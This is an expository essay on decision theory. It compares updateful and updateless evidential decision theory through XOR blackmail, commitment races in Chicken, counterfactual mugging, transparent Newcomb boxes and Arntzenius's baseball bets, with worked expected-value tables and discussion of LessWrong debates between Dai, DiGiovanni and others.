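The letter explains all of this to her. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which in logic means "one or the other but not both". On a LessWrong page that calls the case the *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because people normally mean something else by it.

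Suppose that the predictor never errs and that, before any letter comes, the owner thinks there is a 1% chance of termites. Her two policies have these results:

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

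The termites are equally likely under both policies. Her policy only affects when she hears from the predictor, so the problem has no fixed odds. If the chance of termites is p, paying costs her 1,000 × (1 − p) dollars more on average than refusing. Refusing is therefore the better policy unless she is certain she has termites.

Once she has read the letter, the values are:

V(pay) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000

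The letter can be true only if the house is sound and she pays, or the house is infested and she refuses, so an updateful EDT agent pays. She would also pay a less reliable predictor. If he had a 1% chance of misjudging what an owner would do, refusing would mean an even chance of termites and an expected value of −$500,000, while paying would have an expected value of about −$1,100.

The original version is harsher. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial trader that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the trader's behaviour sends a similar message demanding $100 million. The trader pays because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The expected loss from the scandal alone is $600,000, but a policy of paying raises the trader's expected loss to $100.2 million.

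### An owner who cannot pay

Suppose the owner hears about the predictor in advance, and her bank offers to permanently block any payment to him. If she declines, she can foresee that she will pay whenever the letter comes, so declining is worth −$10,990 and accepting is worth −$10,000. Under EDT, she should accept and would pay the bank up to $990 for the service.

Once the letter arrives, refusing is her only option on the restricted reading, and she does nothing wrong by refusing. On the unrestricted reading, paying is still an option, so by refusing she falls $999,000 short of the maximum.

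This shortfall differs from the concertgoer's, whose friend would have handed her $60 if she had been free to sell her ticket. Nobody would have given the homeowner $999,000, and paying would not have killed any termites. The figure measures how much better the news would have been if she were going to pay. A defender of the unrestricted reading can correctly reply that EDT always measures actions this way, including when it favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But the defender is still left with an odd pattern of blame. Among 10,000 owners with the block, about 100 will get the letter, and on the unrestricted reading all 100 violate EDT, even though the 10,000 as a group are $9.9 million better off than the same number of owners who pay.

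The bound owner should be certain that she has termites, because she knows that the letter is true and that she will not pay. Her commitment fixed her response to the predictor's demand, but it gives her no reason to ignore what the letter implies. She still has to decide whether to call an exterminator and which one, and on either reading she should base those decisions on her new belief.

How confident she should be depends on how sure she is that she will refuse. These are her probabilities of termites after reading the letter but before acting, if the chance that she would pay does not depend on whether the house is infested:

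| Chance that she would pay | Probability of termites given the letter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 0% |

Someone who has only resolved to refuse, and is 99% sure that she will, should think her house is no more likely to have termites than not. Sound houses are so much more common than infested ones that half of the letters such people receive are due to the small chance that they will pay. She can also still pay, and she would rather learn that she had paid than that she had refused.

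More ordinary blackmail would not test the two readings in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish damaging information unless the victim sends her $1,000. Publication would hurt her too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Both EDT and causal decision theory recommend paying once the program is running, and followers of either theory would pay beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. But if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, people who are bound never hear from her, so they never receive evidence that would test their commitment. In the termite case, people who are bound to refuse do get the predictor's letter whenever their houses are infested.

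### An owner who can still pay

DiGiovanni accepts that an EDT agent who has made no commitment should pay. He points out that once she holds a letter from a perfect predictor, it is logically impossible for her to refuse and then find that the house is sound. He adds that an EDT agent can commit beforehand to not paying. His reply to the complaint that EDT agents are easy to exploit therefore covers only those who get the chance to commit.

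Yudkowsky and Soares think it is rational to refuse even without a commitment, because the letter has no effect on whether the house has termites. They also argue that two standard ways of improving EDT's verdicts fail here. One is Ellery Eells's tickle defence, according to which an agent who knows her own motives already has whatever evidence her action could give her. The other is ratification, which involves checking whether an action still looks best once the agent supposes she has decided on it. The owner pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows she will pay.

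According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop her from paying is to reduce her probability of paying to zero, which leaves the value of paying undefined. They cite the philosopher James Joyce's complaint that EDT cannot be the right theory of choice if it succeeds only when somebody else identifies the best action and convinces the agent that she will take it. This complaint doesn't apply to the owner who accepted the bank's offer, because she worked out the best policy herself using EDT's own formula. It does apply to an owner who first learns of the predictor by opening his letter. If the bank offered her the block at that point, accepting would be worth −$1,000,000 and declining −$1,000, so she would decline.

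Her deadline for committing is when she learns whether a letter has come, which may be long after the predictor has decided whether to send one. If she has not yet checked her mailbox, accepting the block is still worth −$10,000 and declining −$10,990, because accepting is evidence that the predictor foresaw that she would refuse to pay. An agent who follows causal decision theory has an earlier deadline in similar problems. Soares and Fallenstein describe an extortionist who uses a copy of a machine's original code to predict whether the machine will give in. If the machine follows causal decision theory, it sees no benefit in modifying itself to resist, since nothing it does now can affect the copy. They say that EDT has a similar instability, but an EDT agent can still commit until she sees the evidence.

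Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR blackmail supports the charge that EDT manages the news, but think their own case supports it better. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. A lamp flashes red or green in each of two rounds. Red is 90% likely after tails and 10% likely after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the lamp so that any later flash is also red. He forgets each round afterwards, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice.

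If John sees red and does not pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may have already rigged the flash he is seeing, in which case it is no evidence about the coin. His confidence then falls to somewhere between 50% and 90%, so under EDT he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this calculation depends on disputed assumptions like those in the Sleeping Beauty problem. No one but John predicts what he will do in this case. Before the first flash, he would have seen that paying leaves the chance of torture at 50% and only costs him money, so he would gladly have bound himself not to pay.

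### Possibilities that the agent never considered

The homeowner's commitment still holds after the letter arrives because she took that possibility into account when she committed. She knew that a policy of refusing would sometimes end with a letter and an infested house, and the $10,000 figure accounts for that outcome. The letter tells her which outcome she got, but it does not show that the policy was a bad choice.

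Other news can reveal that she left something out. Halfway through a board game, a player may discover a rule she had never considered, even as an unlikely possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on LessWrong, calls such a discovery "awareness growth" and asks how it should affect a commitment. The post discusses advanced AI systems that might rush to commit before their rivals do, and so before they have thought of everything that matters.

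Its example is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. One driver is a predictor who moves first. He has foreseen how Alice, the other driver, will respond to each of his moves, and he picks the move that is best for him. Alice sees his move and then makes her own. Say that her payoffs are:

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor dares |
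|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0 | −1 |
| Alice dares | 1 | −10 |

If Alice's policy is to swerve when he dares, he will dare, and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he will swerve, and she gets 1, so she commits to daring.

But some predictors dare no matter what they foresee. The post calls them crazy, although they may just have unusual preferences. If Alice gives this type a probability of q, her policies are worth:

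W(always dare) = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q

W(swerve if he dares) = −1

With these payoffs, swerving is the better policy if q is greater than 2/11, or about 18%.

Now suppose this type had never occurred to Alice. She commits to daring, expects the predictor to swerve, watches him dare, and only then realizes he might be crazy. If she is a closed-minded updateless agent, she ignores the discovery, keeps to her plan, and crashes. According to the post, this approach is dynamically consistent but clearly undesirable when the original beliefs left out something important. It may also give no guidance, for example if a newly discovered rule makes the planned move impossible.

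An open-minded updateless agent asks what probabilities she should have assigned at the outset had she been aware of everything she is aware of now. She then follows the policy that is best by those probabilities, among the policies that fit what she has already done. She does not treat the predictor's move as evidence about which type he is. If she decides that she should have given the crazy type a 10% chance, always daring was worth −0.1 and swerving −1, so she dares. She knows that she will crash, since a normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved. Like the homeowner with the letter, she has followed a good policy and got a bad outcome. If she decides on 50% instead, always daring was worth −4.5, so she swerves. An updateful agent who saw the predictor dare would swerve in both cases.

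The post doesn't say where the revised figure comes from, and much depends on this. A principle of indifference between the two types would give 50%. Studying how evolution shapes bargainers might give a different figure. Another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, requires an agent who learns of a new possibility to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, but it doesn't determine what probability the new one should get. Some philosophers reject even that requirement, because becoming aware of a new possibility can also affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

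Open-mindedness leaves Alice worse off against the normal predictor. If he foresees that his daring will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he will dare. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 1. The post defines a third kind of agent, who revises her policy only when this would not expose her to such exploitation. If this agent revises her probability of facing a crazy driver to 50%, she still dares, although by her revised beliefs daring is worth −4.5 and swerving −1. The post favors the open-minded agent, even though she is sometimes exploitable.

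### Whether a revisable commitment forecloses anything

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, a policy is available to the agent if it agrees with what she has actually done so far. She can still swerve after committing herself to daring. One commenter who approves of the approach writes that "you don't actually get to commit your future-self to things". On this view, the agent does what she would have committed herself to, given some reconstructed set of beliefs.

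If so, when the open-minded Alice dares because she settled on 10%, she is able to swerve, and swerving is worth 9 more than daring by her updated beliefs. She therefore violates updateful EDT on both readings, including the restricted one. Her behaviour fits only updateless EDT, with revised beliefs in place of the ones she started with.

A lock can also allow for revision, but its release condition needs careful design. Suppose the homeowner's bank agrees to lift its block if she learns of a kind of sender she had never considered. The letter comes, and a neighbour mentions an eccentric exterminator who copies the predictor's letter, posts it only to infested houses, and gets rid of the termites for anyone who pays him $1,000. The bank lifts the block. She can now pay, which is worth −$1,000, while refusing is worth −$1,000,000, so an updateful EDT agent pays. She would pay even if she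 thought the exterminator almost certainly did not exist, because if the letter came from the predictor, paying would still be good news.

An open-minded owner would be harder to persuade. Judged from the outset, paying loses $990 on average if the predictor is the sender and saves $9,990 if the exterminator is. She would pay only if she thought she should have given the exterminator at least a 9% chance. For a lock to give the same result, the bank would have to do this calculation itself and lift the block only if that chance was high enough. Otherwise, the predictor could free her to pay just by spreading the story about the exterminator.

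Two commenters on the post raised similar worries about exploitation. One, Dagon, argued that commitments matter because of opponents, so any way of revoking one gives up value. Dagon thought that if Alice doubts her model of the other driver, she should include that doubt in her probabilities from the start rather than plan for later revisions. The authors replied that the open-minded agent gives up nothing in expectation, judged by the beliefs she now thinks she should have had. They agreed that Alice should assign some probability to all her specific hypotheses being wrong, and that this might prevent some bad commitments. But she would still have to decide what to do when a specific new possibility occurred to her.

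The other critic had written the post that named the problem of commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before their rivals can. He objected that open-mindedness just changes the form of the race, because an agent could do something outrageous that nobody had thought of, and open-minded agents would then revise their beliefs and give in. The reply was that if Alice had always known about crazy drivers and thought them common enough, she would have planned to swerve, and normal drivers would have taken advantage of that too, so learning about them late leaves her no worse off than knowing from the start. The critic asked why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, in which someone makes threats because he knows his victim gives in to them. The response was that rivals gain only an incentive to tell Alice things she would have wanted to know at the start,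 and that she can keep thinking without losing the benefits of being updateless.

He also doubted that anyone can cleanly distinguish what she learned from experience and what she worked out by reasoning, which seems necessary for reconstructing her original beliefs. The authors accepted that nobody knows what original beliefs to assign to logical claims, but regarded this as a difficulty for every theory that relies on such beliefs.

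The authors do think an open-minded agent might sometimes want to lock herself into a fixed policy. She would need at least one of three reasons: that staying open-minded takes more computation, that it might lead her to beliefs or preferences she now rejects, or that others would respond differently to a fixed policy. Alice has the third reason if she is sure the predictor is normal, because he would swerve for a driver who could not change her mind.

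## Counterfactual mugging: acting on a commitment nobody made

Counterfactual mugging is usually about someone who, unlike Alice and the homeowner, could not commit herself before the bad news came. An honest predictor that never errs tells a woman that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay after tails. Nothing else depends on her answer. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem to LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Despite the name, the predictor makes no threat, and she is free to walk away.

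If she cares only about her own money, her two policies are worth:

W(pay) = 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = $4,950

W(refuse) = $0

Once she knows that the coin landed tails, the values are:

V(pay) = −$100

V(refuse) = $0

An updateless EDT agent pays, while an updateful one refuses if she is sure that she isn't a simulation the predictor is running to find out what she would do. If she might be a simulation, paying could still win the $10,000.

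The coin is fair whatever her policy, and she hears the result only once, so two of the three conditions for agreement hold. The third, that the branches are separate, fails because what she receives after heads depends on what she would do after tails. In XOR blackmail, an updateful agent pays because paying is good news about her house. Here, paying would only be good news about what she would have received after heads, and she already knows the coin landed tails.

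### Two sisters

Suppose the predictor visits two sisters, Nora and Clara, and the coin lands tails for both. Nora had read about the predictor a week earlier and given her bank an order she cannot cancel, to hand over $100 if the predictor ever asks. The order had an expected value of $4,950 when she gave it. Clara first hears of the predictor when it tells her about the coin.

Nora's $100 leaves her account and Clara keeps hers. The theories judge them as follows, along with a third person who never committed but pays anyway:

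| | Nora (bound, pays) | Clara (not bound, refuses) | Not bound, pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT, restricted reading | No mistake | No mistake | $100 short |
| Updateful EDT, unrestricted reading | $100 short | No mistake | $100 short |
| Updateless EDT | No mistake | Mistake | No mistake |

Both sisters choose correctly only under the restricted reading of updateful EDT. A critic may find this suspicious, because Clara has the same values as Nora, thought the coin equally fair, and would have signed the same order. The only difference is that Nora happened to read about the predictor.

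But accidents often determine what it is rational to do, because they determine people's options and evidence. Suppose a man would have bought fire insurance last January if a salesman had called, but none did, and the year passed without a fire. Nobody thinks he should now send an insurance company the premium. Although the policy would have been a good purchase in January, the money would now buy him nothing, just as Clara's $100 would buy her nothing.

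The comparison fails in one respect. The insurance company would not have compensated the man if his house had burned down, but the predictor would have given Clara $10,000 after heads, even without an order to a bank, if it had foreseen that she would pay after tails. The restricted reading can explain why Nora and Clara act differently without either making a mistake. But not having read the news doesn't fully explain Clara's poor prospects, which also depended on how she makes decisions.

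### Paying without having promised

Updateless EDT is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai developed on LessWrong. On this view, Clara should pay even though she never committed to paying.

In Dai's first formulation, an agent uses the prior to evaluate one action at a time, and he found that she could fail to coordinate with herself. Suppose someone shows her the result of a coin toss and lets her ask for $10 or $20, but gives her nothing unless she would have asked for the same amount after the other result. If she expects she would have asked for $10, she does best to ask for $10 now. Under the revised theory, she compares whole policies, so she asks for $20 after either result. In counterfactual mugging, only her answer after tails matters, and she pays under both versions.

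The main argument for UDT starts from the fact that an updateful EDT agent would gladly sign Nora's order at any time before she hears how the coin landed. She would also want to sign such an order for every similar problem, but she can't think of them all in advance. A UDT agent behaves as if she had made every commitment she would have wanted to make, so she doesn't need the bank or the foresight. If the predictor visits 1,000 people who pay without being bound, they can expect to gain $4.95 million between them, while 1,000 people who refuse as Clara does would receive nothing.

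About half of the people willing to pay would still lose $100. A symmetrical version of the problem, which LessWrong users have also discussed, removes these losses. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives $10,000 to anyone who pays and would also have paid after the other result. People who would pay either way always gain $9,900, compared with nothing for those who would always refuse.

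An updateful EDT agent may also pay here, so the case may not be decisive for updatelessness. Conitzer argued that Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence of her choice in a black one. Likewise, paying after tails is evidence that the agent would have paid after heads. If paying now raises by c the probability that she would have paid after the other result, it is worth 10,000c − 100 dollars more than refusing, so she pays if c is greater than 1%. The original problem is harder for her because she could have received the $10,000 only in an outcome she has ruled out.

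### The branch that did not happen

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* briefly compares his view of Beauty's waking bet to the claim that an agent in counterfactual mugging should pay if she can commit beforehand, but not if she is "born into" the problem. In both cases, he sees no reason to decide as though the result were still unknown, because the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He thinks an agent should consider how likely each world is to be the actual one and what her decision indicates about it. For Clara, the coin's result is settled, and nothing she would learn from her own decision makes up for paying the $100.

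How much this settles depends on whether another Clara exists. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. If the predictor used a quantum coin and this interpretation is correct, there is another Clara in a branch where it landed heads. Suppose our Clara cares about the other Clara's money as much as her own. Paying costs her $100 and is evidence that the other Clara received $10,000, so she should pay even under updateful EDT, without setting aside what she knows about the coin.

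DiGiovanni and Dai argued about worlds that don't exist. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai finds it puzzling that someone who cares only about the real world, and is sure there is only one, would ever want to bind her later self, since the later self will know more about which world is real.

DiGiovanni answered with the case of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. In the desert, she is better off if he predicts that she will pay, but once she reaches a cash machine in the city, she is better off keeping her money. Her later self has more information but also different incentives. This seems an adequate answer to the puzzle. Nora bound herself because the predictor rewards people who will pay and she could still hope for the reward, not because she expected to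 be badly informed after the toss.

In the same exchange, Dai accepted that people who care only about the real world may have a reason to reject UDT, but he wasn't convinced that an altruist should care only about the real world. DiGiovanni replied that he does. As far as he can tell, people usually justify acting as though they cared about nonexistent worlds by saying that rationality requires consistency over time, and he sees no independent motivation for that requirement. He doubted that further argument would help because, in his experience, people have different basic intuitions about this.

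### Which earlier self to obey

Dai also suggested, in a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, that agents who foresee conflicts with their later selves would make themselves updateless. The commenter calls *Where do selfish values come from* his own post, and readers of that post call its author Wei. He was thinking of someone who expects her later self to have more computing power. Fixing every action now would be wasteful, so she would fix only the beliefs her later self will use to judge policies.

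DiGiovanni agreed, but held that these should be the beliefs she has when she modifies herself. For a coin toss, the date of those beliefs hardly matters. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* explains the 0.5 in the calculation as the probability of each result until the predictor announced one. Anyone who had not yet heard the result would have used the same figure.

Other questions don't come with an obvious starting point. Suppose the predictor's offer concerns whether a certain medieval king could read. If he could, it gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if he couldn't. If he couldn't, it asks for $100. When p is her probability that he could read, a policy of paying is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars. A woman who has slowly learned more about the king would value that policy differently at different ages:

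| Age | Probability that the king could read | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | $4,950 |
| 25 | 5% | $405 |
| 35 | 0.5% | −$49.50 |

The predictor now tells her that the king was illiterate and asks for the money. She should pay if she goes by the beliefs she had at fifteen or twenty-five, and refuse if she goes by those she had at thirty-five. If she had actually made herself updateless at twenty-five, DiGiovanni's answer would be clear. If she never did, he would say she should use everything she knows, which means refusing.

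Dai's best argument in the exchange challenges this last step. It concerns someone who isn't yet sure that updatelessness is correct, but resolves that, if he is ever convinced, he will make himself updateless with respect to the beliefs he has today. Years later he is convinced. But he may then reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen, using the beliefs he had then, if he had known about the idea. He didn't make it because of a historical accident, which he can now correct. Why shouldn't he act as if he had made the resolution at fifteen?

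DiGiovanni replied that he is making no mistake from his current perspective, although a hypothetical predecessor choosing between plans might have preferred a different one. To show otherwise, someone would have to show that he lacks the information he claims to be updating on. He also doubted that the original resolution would do everything its maker hoped. A person might make it to keep cooperating with agents who have similar beliefs, but once their beliefs diverge, the person's decisions may no longer be much evidence about the other agents' decisions.

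This is a consistent place to stop, and updateless theorists have trouble finding another. If a resolution that an agent never made at fifteen binds it now, it is hard to see why one it never made at five should bind it less. This reasoning leads back to a prior that reflects no experience at all, and Demski doubted that realistic agents have one. Another commenter objected even to commitments that someone really did make when young, asking Dai whether he would want his ten-year-old self to have the power to lock in his future.

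The choice of prior also involves beliefs about the predictor. Suppose a second predictor gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. If Clara's prior assigns probability q to meeting only the second predictor and 1 − q to meeting only the first, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − q) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000q. Refusing is better if q is more than about 33%. Meeting the first predictor doesn't change q, because an updateless agent sets that evidence aside. She may therefore refuse to pay the first predictor because of the second one's reward, even though she knows she didn't meet the second.

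Dai did not think a decision theory could settle which prior a human should use. He pointed out that people are guided by ideas, including philosophical ones, and have no well-defined algorithm with a utility function to consult. He didn't know what philosophers would eventually conclude about the question. DiGiovanni agreed about human minds and saw no conflict with his own view.

Elsewhere, Dai writes that he no longer fully endorses UDT, though he still prefers it to every other specific approach he knows. In the same discussion, he was sceptical of talk about commitment, and compared one proposed commitment to an agent yelling at another agent to do something the other doesn't want to do. DiGiovanni asked how this fitted with his support for UDT. Dai answered that if his future self follows something like UDT, it will be because he thinks it is right, not because of an earlier commitment.

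### A separate theory of commitment

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* separates two things that Dai wants to keep together. On its account, decision theory concerns which choices are rational, and commitment theory concerns how people should force their future selves to be irrational. Refusing is therefore the rational choice for Clara, but she would pay if she had made the general resolution Schmied recommends, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

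The resolution would make the sisters' story depend much less on luck. Nora needed to hear about this particular predictor in time, but Clara could have made a general resolution years ago, without imagining anyone like him, and it would still have covered his request. If she could still refuse after making it, paying would violate updateful EDT, even on the restricted reading. Schmied can accept this because, on his account, the resolution is supposed to make people do things that are irrational according to decision theory.

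Schmied claims that making the resolution is tautologically good. An EDT agent has good reason to agree about news that hasn't arrived yet. But suppose Clara first considers the resolution after the predictor has told her the coin landed tails. If the resolution covers his request, making it costs her $100 and gains her nothing. She would do better to make a narrower resolution that applies only to what she learns from now on, which is roughly how DiGiovanni thinks people should make themselves updateless. Justifying the wider resolution would take something like Dai's argument about the fifteen-year-old.

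One reader of the post suggested dating the commitment this way: in concrete problems, it seems enough to imagine committing at some time before one first learns that one will face the problem. By this test Clara should pay, since she thought heads and tails equally likely until the predictor spoke. The woman with the king should refuse if we imagine her committing just before the predictor spoke, because by then her probability had fallen to 0.5%. But the test also lets us imagine her committing at twenty-five, when she hadn't heard of the problem either, so it still permits both answers.

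Schmied thinks a version with a deterministic coin shows why a separate theory is necessary. The predictor might, for example, use a distant digit of π, counting even as heads and odd as tails. Once someone learns that the digit is odd, she knows it could never have been even. Will MacAskill has proposed applying causal decision theory to dispositions and rules as well as to acts. Schmied objects that someone who has already learned the digit will give no weight to the other result, even when evaluating a disposition. She might pay if she had formed the right disposition earlier, but she would fail in situations she hadn't anticipated.

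That is a real difference between updating and not updating, though it also makes the choice of prior harder. An updateless agent must assign a probability to the digit being even as if she had not done the arithmetic. A sufficiently powerful agent may always have known the answer, and it isn't clear why she should pretend otherwise.

Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory comes closest to Schmied's view in the academic literature. It tells people to do what they would have bound themselves to do, and Meacham calls such acts rational. Schmied considers this a drawback because it makes the theory's verdicts seem absurd in extreme cases such as the bomb case.

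Dai raised the opposite objection in the discussion of Schmied's post. He thought getting the meaning of "rational" right mattered more than making UDT's recommendations easier to accept. He wanted to rule out a more elegant account, on which people should simply do what is rational at all times, before conceding that they should make their future selves irrational. Schmied answered that the new framing was mainly a way to start a conversation, and that he didn't ultimately believe it himself because he thinks these disputes can't avoid metaphysics. He also suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that spreading a convenient but mistaken concept would cause confusion later. He asked how well the framing had worked in conversation, and Schmied said he hadn't tried it yet.

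Another commenter returned to the question of how much to forget. Some followers of EDT hope to cooperate with distant civilisations whose decisions correlate with their own. If they set aside everything they have observed, they may lose their reasons for thinking their own values are common in the universe, and so give more weight to other values. Schmied found this selective, because someone who had really forgotten that much would also not know that the universe was large enough to contain distant civilisations. He preferred to ask directly what exists and what matters, the same questions that divide Dai and DiGiovanni over Clara.

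### Whether the intuition to pay counts

Some people feel strongly that Clara should pay, and others that she should refuse. DiGiovanni's *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) argues that neither feeling is a reason, because judging that someone should do something means claiming that she has decisive reasons to do it. Any justification for the judgment must come from those reasons, so the judgment itself can't be an additional reason. Strong reactions can help people find candidate reasons, which they should then assess on their merits.

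He illustrates the error with a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game because playing seems right, then assigns high probabilities to the winning outcomes because that would justify playing. In counterfactual mugging, someone would make the same mistake if she decided that the heads world must matter, or that her beliefs at fifteen must have authority, because she already felt sure that Clara should pay. She needs an independent reason for either belief. The same goes for someone who is sure that Clara should refuse and concludes from this that only the real world matters.

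The method doesn't exclude updatelessness. DiGiovanni's essay cites the apparent irrationality of dynamic inconsistency as an example of a reason, though a vague one. An updateless theorist can give that reason, or the principle that people should carry out the policy that was best in advance, and say that it needs no further support. DiGiovanni's own starting point, that people should act on what they now believe about the actual world, is basic in the same way.

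DiGiovanni resists some common arguments for updateless theories. One is that people who pay end up richer. They do on average across everyone the predictor might visit, but among the people it asks for money, those who refuse are $100 better off. He holds that performance can't decide between decision theories, because they disagree about what performing well under uncertainty means. He is also wary of objections to a pattern of choices across several situations, such as wanting to sign an order on Monday and refusing to pay on Friday, because they don't identify anything wrong with the preference on Friday. He would rather make commitments, when his current beliefs and values recommend them, than change his decision theory. Nora made such a commitment, but Clara had no chance to.

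A defender of the intuition may say that it tracks a good reason that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni accepts that intuitions can be evidence in this way, but thinks they need a track record. People seldom find out whether their reactions to strange decision problems reflected good reasons or irrelevant ones, so he gives these reactions little weight once the obvious candidate reasons have been examined.

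An irrelevant reason to pay can easily influence judgments about counterfactual mugging, because in ordinary life people who make unusual offers may come back. Suppose Clara thinks there is a probability r that the predictor will return with a new coin, and her choice today is a sure sign of what she would do then. Paying now is then worth 4,950r − 100 dollars more than refusing, so even an updateful EDT agent would pay if r were greater than about 2%. Nesov's version excludes this reason by stipulating that her answer affects nothing else, but people who imagine the scene may still be responding to the chance of another visit.

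## Transparent boxes and baseball bets: whether the ability to bind oneself excuses the theory

Nora and Clara both follow EDT, but Clara had worse prospects because she heard about the predictor too late to give her bank an order. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against blaming the missing opportunity rather than the theory, as a defender of EDT may want to do.

Meacham uses "binding" to mean having extra actions to choose from, each of which leads straight to the outcome of some course of action. Binding in this sense works like the venue's lock, not like a resolution. The word could also mean having the willpower to carry out one's plans, but that would not make an EDT agent any richer. If her plan agrees with EDT, she would have followed it anyway, and if she carries out a plan that conflicts with EDT, she is no longer following the theory.

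### Choosing with the money in sight

Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. This is equivalent to having to look into the opaque box before choosing. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the agent sees, so an EDT agent takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and doesn't put the million dollars in the first box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the EDT agent gets $11,000 on average, while people who always take only the first box average $990,000.

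If she could bind herself before looking, she would commit to taking only the first box. She would do so even if the predictor had already filled the boxes, because under EDT her commitment is evidence of what it predicted. Suppose she does this and then sees the million. On the restricted reading, she makes no mistake by leaving the $1,000 in the other box. On the unrestricted reading, she falls $1,000 short of her best option, as she would if the first box had turned out to be empty.

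### Betting after hearing the result

The other case comes from Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*. Mary, who follows EDT, is betting on a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. She must place one of these bets on every game:

| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
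| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

With only this information, she would back the Yankees. But before each bet, a predictor who is never wrong tells her whether she will win or lose it, without saying which team will win the game. The values are then:

| Announcement | V(bet on the Yankees) | V(bet on the Red Sox) |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | +$1 | +$2 |
| "You will lose" | −$2 | −$1 |

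If Mary knows that she will win her bet, backing the Red Sox means that the Red Sox will win and pay her $2. If she knows that she will lose, backing the Red Sox limits the loss to $1. She therefore bets on the Red Sox after either announcement. In Meacham's version there are ten games, so she can expect to win one bet and lose nine:

1 × $2 − 9 × $1 = −$7

Someone who had bound herself to the Yankees before the announcements could expect to win nine bets and lose one:

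9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = +$7

Mary would pay up to $14 beforehand to be bound in this way.

In this problem, the odds of hearing good news depend on how a person bets. Someone who always backs the Yankees hears it nine times in ten, while someone who always backs the Red Sox hears it one time in ten. Betting on the Yankees is the better policy because it makes good announcements more common, but once Mary has heard an announcement, her calculation no longer includes this advantage. The homeowner's policy of refusing to pay the predictor had the same kind of advantage.

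No one can consistently carry out policies of switching teams according to the announcement. Suppose someone would back the Red Sox if told that she would win and the Yankees if told that she would lose. Whenever the Yankees are going to win, her bet would make either announcement false. Meacham therefore stipulates that people with such dispositions may not bet.

The unrestricted reading has a strange result for the bettor who bound herself to the Yankees. When she hears that she will win, she gets $1, although V(bet on the Red Sox) is $2. When she hears that she will lose, she loses $2, although V(bet on the Red Sox) is −$1. On this reading she violates EDT in all ten games, falling short by $1 each time and $10 in total, yet she finishes the series $14 better off than Mary.

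Arntzenius also objects to preferences that foreseeably reverse when an agent learns something. He imagines a friend who starts with your beliefs and shares your utilities, then learns something he may not tell you. He can only advise you how to act, and surely you should follow his advice. Your later self has likewise only learned more, so you should trust its advice too. Yet before an announcement, Mary would pay to avoid acting on the advice she will give herself afterwards.

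She can reply that this advice is uninformative, because it will be "bet on the Red Sox" whatever she hears. That is true, but it makes the reversal stranger. If she already knows what she will prefer after every possible announcement, it is hard to see why she should have to wait for one. Arntzenius himself warns against reasoning separately about "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", since which one is true depends partly on the bet. EDT avoids this mistake before the announcement by using conditional probabilities. After the announcement, Mary has only one of the two cases left to consider.

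### Eve and the apple

The suggestion that such losses are not EDT's fault comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003). In one of the paper's puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a finite time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden.

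In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. If Eve is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces, she will be expelled even if she refuses the first one. If she is going to take only finitely many others, taking the first one won't get her expelled. Either way, she does better to take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing everything.

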